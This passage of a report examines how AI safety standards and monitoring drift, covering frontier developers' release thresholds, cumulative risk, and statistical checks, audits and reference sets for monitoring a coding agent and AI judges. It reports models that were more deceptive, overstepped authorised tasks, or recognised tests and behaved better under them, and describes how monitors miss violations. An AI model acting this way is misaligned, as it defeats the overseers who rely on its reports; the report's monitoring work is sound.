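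But a company would first have to know how capable the other model is and how good its safeguards are. Anthropic could not say for certain whether its own Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, and it would know much less about a competitor's model. Developers also keep some safeguards secret, so a competitor could easily underestimate them.

Williams and colleagues also point out that some harms grow with the number of users. Suppose two companies have 100 million users each, and a model gives seriously harmful health advice to one user in a million with strict safeguards and three in a million with weak ones. If one company is strict and the other is not, 400 people receive the advice. If the strict company relaxes its safeguards to match, 600 do. A criminal can choose the weaker model, but most users aren't looking for it and will use the model they have.

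### Twenty increases of 5%

Even an accurate comparison can let risk build up. Suppose each new model may add 5% to the risk of the last one released, whichever company released it. After n releases,

risk = starting risk × 1.05ⁿ.

After 20 releases the risk is 2.65 times its starting level. No single company needs to have made a large change. Two competitors could take turns releasing models, each correctly reporting that its new model was only slightly riskier than the other's. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" effect. They also describe a sudden version, in which one company drops its safeguards and several others follow at once because their policies allow it.

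Small steps are also very hard to measure. If a model gives dangerous help in 10% of test cases, a 5% relative increase takes the rate to 10.5%. A developer would need about 58,000 test cases for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. After 20 such steps the rate would be 26.5%, and about 80 cases for each model would be enough to detect the difference from the original 10%. A developer that compares each model only with the one before it could miss an increase that a fairly small test against the first model would reveal.

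OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer would help prevent two companies from taking turns lowering their standards, if both made and kept it. But the promise covers only safeguards, and a more capable model with slightly better safeguards can still be more dangerous.

Part of Anthropic's policy uses a fixed baseline. A model crosses its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons if a well-resourced team using the model could do work that would "otherwise" require one of a few world-leading specialists. In a footnote, Anthropic suggests that "otherwise" might mean in a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. Against that baseline, 20 small improvements add up, whereas if each new model were compared with the latest ones, it might seem to add almost nothing, and none would ever cross the threshold.

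The footnote is only an example and applies to only one threshold. Anthropic also changed the threshold itself in May 2026. The February version covered models that could "significantly help" a team make such weapons, while the current one covers models that can substitute for scarce experts. Mowshowitz worries that this overlooks other ways a model could help. But the current version also includes weapons with effects comparable to COVID-19, while the February version covered only far more destructive ones, so the revision was not simply a loosening.

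A fixed baseline also has drawbacks. Over time, it becomes harder to say what a team could have done with the models of 2023, and a company may have to withhold a model even though criminals can already get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic's policy handles this by requiring every report to assess absolute risk, even if the company also argues that its own contribution is small. If that argument is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must approve the report. Anthropic must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

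### Whether a threshold should ever become more lenient

Mowshowitz expects any leading AI company to change a threshold, or otherwise ignore it, if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He accepts that rules must sometimes become more lenient, because otherwise nobody would dare to make them strict. But he thinks the bar for changing a rule should be much higher than it is, especially when a release is pending, and that companies should be willing to make real sacrifices to follow a rule they have come to consider foolish. These policies were originally meant to decide in advance what to do if a model reached a certain capability. A company that reconsiders the decision when the model arrives loses most of that benefit.

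Williams and Freund defend the February rewrite, with some reservations. They see three options for a company that can't meet its own conditions alone: pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the escape clause, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last because the escape clause would tempt the company to argue that its own contribution to risk was small even when it wasn't. On balance they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't keep. They say Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, has made a similar case, arguing that the strictest security standards are not currently achievable and that sufficient regulation does not look likely.

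They also warn that without the promise to pause, Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding reports like Anthropic's. They add that the new system relies heavily on Anthropic to set its own goals and judge its own progress.

The defence works better for the promise to pause than for the capability threshold. Competitors partly determine how a company can realistically respond to a dangerous model, but they don't affect whether the model can do the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic could have kept AI R&D-4 as a threshold that required it to tell the public, while admitting that it could not promise to pause there. It concedes in its policy that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding consequences. Such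 a threshold would have given outsiders a fixed marker before the declaration of November 2026.

### Releases that companies held back

Developers do sometimes give up a release to uphold a standard. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI could have relaxed the requirement on the grounds that some overstepping was normal for a more capable agent, but it gave up the release and brought out a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

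This is the best recent example of a release standard that stayed in place when a finished model failed it. To confirm that it also stayed in place for the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, an outsider would need to know whether that model took the same tests and had to reach the same scores.

Anthropic has held back models as well, even though it dropped its promise to do so. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause does not apply to development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that halting development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that companies need to slow down. He proposes laws that would include speed limits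 on recursive self-improvement.

Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would pause even when its policy implied it would. The November decision suggests that a company can be more cautious than its written commitments. But customers and regulators can't plan around caution that depends on the judgement of whoever is in charge, and a later chief executive could end a voluntary pause without breaking any rule. If Anthropic published, before running its tests, the results that would justify resuming releases, outsiders could judge whether its models had improved enough or the company had merely become impatient.

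## Ways to keep a standard fixed while the monitoring adapts

A standard published in advance can still change in practice, because the tests, judges and reviewers that a developer uses to apply it can shift while its wording stays the same. But the developer can't freeze its monitoring, because users, tasks and models keep changing. Most safeguards therefore keep one part fixed while others adapt, so that people can see when the adapting parts diverge from the fixed one.

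### A test for sudden change and a test for slow change

The developer of the coding agent can run two tests on its out-of-scope rate at once. One compares each day with a moving baseline, to catch sudden jumps. The other catches slow rises by comparing the rate with a fixed target and adding up small differences. The statistician E. S. Page introduced this cumulative-sum test in 1954. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a university course, gives the version that looks only for rises:

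new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + today's score − 0.5).

Each day, the developer adds that day's score to a running total and subtracts 0.5, but never lets the total go below zero. The score is how many standard deviations the day's result is above the first-month average, and it is negative if the result is below. An alarm goes off when the total passes 5. The subtraction makes the total tend to fall when nothing has changed, and the floor at zero stops a long good spell from cancelling out a later rise. Bourazas recommends subtracting half the shift the developer most wants to catch, so 0.5 suits a shift of 1 standard deviation.

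In the running example the rate rises by 0.1 sd a day. Ignoring random variation, the total develops like this:

| Day | Out-of-scope rate | Score | Score minus 0.5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.10% | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 2.12% | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 2.16% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 2.20% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 2.24% | 1.2 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| 14 | 2.28% | 1.4 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| 15 | 2.30% | 1.5 | 1.0 | 5.5 |

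The alarm goes off on day 15, when the rate has moved by 1.5 sd. A limit of 3 sd on single days would take twice as long, even with the first month as a fixed baseline. The developer gets 35 days' warning before the rate passes the 3.0% that customers can tolerate. The total was last zero on day 5, so the developer can estimate that the rise began around day 6 and look for what changed that week.

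This works only if the target stays fixed. If the developer instead measured each day's gap from a one-week moving average, the gap would settle at 0.4 sd. That is less than the 0.5 the test subtracts every day, so the total would stay at zero however far the rate rose.

The test rarely gives false alarms. According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, a version that checks for both rises and falls gives a false alarm about once in 465 observations. A developer checking only for rises would therefore get one about every two and a half years. The test takes about 10 observations to catch a sudden, lasting shift of 1 sd, compared with 44 for a 3 sd limit on single observations. The single-observation limit is slightly faster for a shift of 3 sd, so engineers often run both.

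These figures assume that the developer knows the true average and that one day's rate doesn't depend on the day before, and neither is quite true. Thirty days of data give the average only to within about 0.18 sd. If the first month happened to be better than the agent's true average by that much, false alarms would come about once every 225 days, according to an approximation that Bourazas gives. Correlation between days can increase false alarms even more. In one of his examples, a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring observations raises their frequency from one in 200 to one in 38. A coding agent's rates probably are correlated, because a customer's large project can last for weeks. The usual remedy is to model the correlation and test what is left over. But the developer must fit that model to the original data and not refit it later, because refitting would move the baseline.

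Someone also has to act on an alarm. The total keeps climbing until somebody restarts it, and the easiest way to silence the alarm is to adopt the current rate as the new target. A developer who has repaired the agent should keep the old target and restart the total at 2.5 instead of zero. According to the textbook's figures, the higher starting value cuts the average time to catch a 1 sd shift from about 10 observations to 6, with only slightly more false alarms, so a failed repair shows up sooner.

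### Judging the same cases again

Neither test can distinguish a worse agent from a stricter judge or harder tasks. To do that, the developer needs a fixed reference, such as an old version of the agent or a set of old cases. If it runs last year's agent on copies of this month's tasks and that agent also oversteps more than it used to, the tasks or the judging must have changed. If it gives the judge last year's cases again and the verdicts differ, the judge has changed. Chen and colleagues applied the same logic when they used unchanged models to correct for a shift in the voting.

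*Who Drifted* turns this into a continuous check on an AI judge. People label 200 answers before monitoring begins. For every five new answers from the product, the judge also re-scores one of the 200, chosen at random, and the software tracks the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels. Changes in the product can't affect those 200 answers, so a change in the gap suggests that the judge has changed. The software limits false alarms with imaginary bets, as Farran's detector does.

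In the main test, one Gemini model was actually replaced with another that was slightly more lenient, by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 labelled answers, the check detected the change in all 60 runs, typically after about 500 new answers. With 50 labelled answers, re-scored a quarter as often, it detected the change in 4 of 60 runs. On a second data set, of text summaries, the check detected the change in 50 of 60 runs when it used the larger labelled set.

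Using too few references can be worse than missing a change, because the developer may blame the wrong thing. When the judge became much harsher in a simulation, the small set of references reacted so slowly that the software attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs. This never happened with the larger set. The software can also wait before identifying a cause, to give the references time to react. With the larger set and a wait of 300 answers, it correctly identified a real change to the judge's instructions as the cause in 110 of 120 runs. But if the product and the judge get worse together, the software reports only the judge, so the developer has to check the product again afterwards.

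The whole system cost about 64% as much as having the expensive judge score every answer, and the references accounted for less than a third of that cost. Because the system averages over all topics, it could miss a judge that became lenient only about code if few of the references involved code.

An average can hide other changes as well. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how old and new versions of three AI judges scored the same research proposals. The new Qwen judge was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient, which a developer can largely correct for in the average. The new Gemma judge's average barely moved, but it was harsher on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. No single correction can fix that, so the developer has to re-score the old cases or keep the old judge. A developer shouldn't use the new Mistral judge, which gave 93% of 300 proposals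 the same score even though it wrote a specific rationale for each.

Zhang and Yang propose checking for all three problems with about 200 calls to the judges before a switch. They set the check's limits after seeing most of their data, but it then worked on two further pairs of models. The check is better at detecting a change than at measuring it. On 48 references, GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations harsher than GPT-5.4, but on a larger set of proposals the difference was 0.73 standard deviations.

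Even a very small set of repeated test items can reveal that a vendor has changed a model without notice. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), every AI judge scored the same 12 essays at the start, at the day boundary and at the end of data collection, because some vendors can change which model a name refers to. *QuantiBias* (2026) reports that a Gemini judge labelled the same 150 answers differently a day later, although the researchers had changed nothing.

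### Random audits and blinded reviewers

References reveal a change in the judge, but they can't show what a monitor misses in current traffic. To find what it misses, people have to read a random sample of the sessions that raised no alarm.

Take the monitor whose threshold rose from 0.6 to 0.9 over four months. In the fourth month, reviewers missed 120 violations among the 1,400 sessions that scored between 0.6 and 0.9. Suppose they had also read 200 of those 1,400 at random. They would have found about 17 violations, and because they read one session in seven, the estimate for the whole group is

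violations found / share sampled = 17 / (1/7) = 119.

Allowing for chance, the true number would lie between about 70 and 170. Adding the 60 flagged violations would have shown that the agent had improved much less than the recorded drop from 180 to 60 suggested, and perhaps not at all.

*Who Drifted* gives evidence against trying to save effort by reading only the unflagged sessions that nearly raised an alarm. In one experiment, a cheap judge scored everything, and an expensive judge checked a sample for a decline that the cheap judge couldn't detect. When the sample concentrated on cases near the cheap judge's threshold, it caught the decline only by growing so large that it cost almost 90% as much as checking everything. Methods that didn't rely on the cheap judge's scores cost between about a fifth and two fifths as much as checking everything. Developers can still sample high-scoring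 sessions more heavily, as long as every session has some known chance of selection.

The same experiments support using separate estimates for each kind of task. When a mild decline affected only one topic, a single overall average missed it in every run, even with 30% of answers sampled.

Random audits need large samples to catch rare harms. If 1 session in 10,000 is harmful, an audit of 200 sessions will find no harmful ones about 98% of the time. Audits also require people to read ordinary users' work, which customers may reasonably refuse to allow.

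Reviewers who know that a session raised no alarm may read it less carefully. The developer can avoid this by mixing flagged and unflagged sessions and hiding the monitor's scores, the date and the name of the model. Hiding the date also lets the developer measure whether the reviewers' standard has shifted. Suppose they judged 2.0% of actions out of scope in January and 2.4% in June. In June they also re-judge January's actions, mixed in with the new ones, and mark only 1.2% of them out of scope. By the June standard the rate has doubled, from 1.2% to 2.4%. The original judgments showed a much smaller rise because the reviewers had become more lenient.

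The developer would need about 1,900 actions from each month to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 1.2% and 2.4%. Blinding can also fail, because a new model may write in a recognisable style or use tools that didn't exist in January. The developer can check for this by asking reviewers to guess which month each action came from. If they are right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed.

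### Two systems that check their own updates

Netflix combines several of these safeguards. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes AI judges that check short texts about why a viewer might like a film or series. If a text fails, the system sends the judge's reason back to the model that wrote it. The model may try up to three more times before the system drops the text. In tests, the system evaluated hundreds of thousands of texts a week.

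Each week, people label a sample of about 300 texts. It includes texts that passed at once, texts that passed after revision and texts that the system dropped, so the reviewers can find both kinds of error. At least three people rate each text, and the majority verdict counts as correct. Netflix then scores the judge and each rater against that verdict and requires

judge's score ≥ raters' average score − 2 × raters' standard deviation.

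If the judge falls below this limit on any measure, the company revises the judge's written instructions, or rubric. The new rubric goes live only after manual review, and staff keep the old one in case they need to go back to it. During a five-week trial the judge never fell below the limit, which is encouraging but also means that the automatic repair has never been needed in live use.

The limit depends on how much the raters disagree. If three raters score 95%, 90% and 85%, the judge must reach 80%. If they score 95%, 80% and 65%, it needs only 50%. Kong and colleagues chose this so that a week of difficult texts would not count against the judge. But careless raters would also lower the limit. A fixed minimum, say 75%, would keep it from falling too far.

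Netflix also adds some of the weekly samples to the benchmark it uses to tune the judge. The benchmark started with about 900 texts, roughly as many as the company samples in three weeks. Netflix chooses which new texts to keep so that passes and failures stay balanced, but the mix still depends on what the system has been producing. People label the texts, so the judge's own verdicts don't become the standard, and the additions probably make the judge better at current texts. But they also make the benchmark weaker as a fixed reference, because a 90% score in January and a 90% score in June would be based on different texts.

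The labels can change too. When reviewers keep finding a problem that the rules don't cover, Netflix's experts revise the guidelines, and both the raters and the judge then follow the new version. The judge could agree with the raters as closely as ever while both had drifted from the original standard. Kong and colleagues don't describe a set of texts that stays the same throughout. Netflix could easily add one by setting aside a few hundred of the original texts with their original labels and never using them for tuning.

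*Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes a tool that compares what users type to a coding agent with example sentences about good and bad working habits. It raises an alert when a request looks more like the bad examples than the good ones. Users can mark an alert as right or wrong. If they mark it wrong, the request becomes a new example of acceptable behaviour, and the bad example that triggered the alert loses weight.

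This lets users' feedback change the standard directly. A user who is tired of alerts could mark a correct one as wrong, and the tool would then treat bad behavior as good. Before switching to the new examples, though, the tool tests both the old and new sets on the same 100 requests, half good and half bad. For each set, it calculates the share of good–bad pairs in which it ranks the bad request as worse. It accepts the new examples if this share rises by more than 0.005, rejects them if it falls by more than 0.01, and otherwise marks the result as marginal.

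The idea is sound, but the test set is too small for such fine limits. Fifty good and fifty bad requests make 2,500 pairs, so a gain of 13 pairs is enough for acceptance, and a better score on a single request could produce that gain. The 100 requests are also no longer independent of the examples, because Wang rephrased ten that the tool got wrong and added them to the bad examples. This helped raise the score from 0.84 to 0.92, but he warns that the higher figure doesn't show how the tool would do on new requests. The tool scored 0.83 on a separate set taken from real sessions and labeled by another AI model. Wang has frozen that set and barred anyone from tuning on it, so it would be a better test for accepting changes than the original 100.

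### Rules for changing the criterion itself

Sometimes the standard is wrong and has to change. As with an exception, the developer should write down the reason before the change takes effect. This takes almost no effort, but the developer must not be able to rewrite the reason afterwards. Wang's tool keeps a tamper-evident log of changes to its examples. Reviewers can use such a log to verify when somebody changed a criterion and what it was before, but not whether the change was wise.

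Publishing the old and new versions of a standard side by side shows outsiders which words changed. The comparison is more useful if it includes a few dozen borderline cases with the verdict on each under both versions, and the same model's scores under both. Without the cases, a reader may not notice that a small edit permits a lot more. Comparing the texts also won't reveal whether staff have started to interpret an unchanged rule more leniently.

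Someone who doesn't gain from the release should approve the change. Independent approval takes time, and the approver may depend on the launch team for information, as the officials who approved Challenger's launch depended on others. Recording refusals helps. If an approver has accepted every proposal for two years, the proposals may all have been good, but outsiders would want to see some of them.

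A developer can remove much of the pressure by deciding in advance which changes it may make. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows this for medical devices that use AI. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a manufacturer describe the changes it plans, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects they could have. The FDA reviews the plan with the device. If it authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application for each one.

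According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), a plan should specify the events that trigger retraining, the results a new version must achieve, and test data that the manufacturer keeps apart from training. The manufacturer must also check that functions it didn't mean to change haven't got worse. Changes must stay within the device's intended use. Healthcare Dive reports that the FDA has authorised plans under all three of its main routes to market.

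A plan for the coding agent might let the developer raise the monitor's threshold if the false alarm rate stays above 1% for two months. The monitor would still have to catch at least 85% of 500 known violations not used to tune it, or the old threshold would stay. The developer could then adapt its monitoring quickly, but the plan would not let it change the 3.0% limit on the agent's behaviour without separate approval.

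The comparison with medicine has limits. A device that reads X-rays has a narrow intended use, so its maker can list most of the changes it will need, but a general-purpose agent may gain abilities within months that no plan covered. The FDA can also refuse a plan, whereas a developer that approves its own plan can change it whenever it becomes inconvenient. A voluntary plan would still help, because others could see if the developer broke it.

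Outside audits address the problem of companies checking themselves. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for giving independent experts secure access to confidential information so they can examine leading developers. They define four levels of assurance, the first of which matches the best current practice. The second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, requires more access and less trust in what the company says. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the methods for the top two levels don't exist yet.

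An audit can go out of date within days, since developers constantly adjust their models and software. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and want the finding to lapse automatically when those conditions are no longer met. For example, a finding that the coding monitor catches 85% of violations might lapse when the developer changes the model, the monitor or its threshold.

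Auditors also need the freedom to choose what they measure. If they check only whether a company follows its current policy, a company that has just weakened the policy will pass. They should also compare the policy with earlier versions, and they could keep a set of test cases that the company never sees. The biggest weakness is that a company that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit, and a search for other ways to pay auditors.

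### When frozen references go out of date

The main objection to these methods is that no reference stays useful for long. Tasks that were typical of coding agents two years ago may be trivial now. Test cases and their answers can leak into a newer model's training data. A model that recognises a test may also behave better in it than in deployment.

All three problems occur, and they are easier to detect than to prevent. Zhang and Yang found that the newer Qwen judge could identify 29% of their research proposals, compared with 12% for the older one. Rewriting the titles cut this to 3%. The two judges also differed more on proposals that the models recognised, but those were older and better rated than the rest, so recognition may not explain the difference. A developer can look for leaks by writing new tasks that closely match the old ones. If an agent oversteps in 1% of the old tasks and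 4% of the new ones, it has probably learned the old tasks or recognises them as tests. References based on real sessions are harder to recognise than invented ones, but somebody has to remove customers' private details first.

The developer also has to replace references on a schedule, with a period in which it uses the old and new sets together. Suppose the agent oversteps in 4% of the old tasks and, in the same week, in 6% of the new ones. The agent is the same, so the new tasks must be harder. If a later version oversteps in 7% of the new tasks, then

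total change = (6 − 4) + (7 − 6) = 2 + 1.

Two points of the rise come from the new tasks and only one from the agent. Without the overlap, the developer would blame the agent for all three points or dismiss them as the effect of harder tasks. *QuantiBias* used an overlap of this kind when its Gemini judge changed. It took samples of 150 answers from the groups scored before the change and had the judge score them again on the same day as the rest.

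An overlap needs many cases. With 500 tasks in each set, the estimated difference of 2 points is nearly useless because it could be wrong by about 2.7 points either way. With 5,000 tasks, the error shrinks to about 0.9 points. Errors also accumulate with each replacement, so a long chain of overlaps can turn into another slowly moving baseline. The total error grows roughly with the square root of the number of replacements. Even with 5,000 tasks in each set, the comparison with the first set could be off by about 3.4 points after 16 quarterly replacements, almost as much as the original rate.

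To guard against this, the developer can keep a small core of references that it never replaces and seldom uses, perhaps once a year under an auditor's control. A core of 1,000 tasks would measure a rate near 4% to within about 1.2 percentage points, however often the other references had changed. The core will gradually become less typical of what customers ask for, but it can still show whether the agent respects limits on the old tasks as well as it once did. The newer references can cover the requests it no longer represents.
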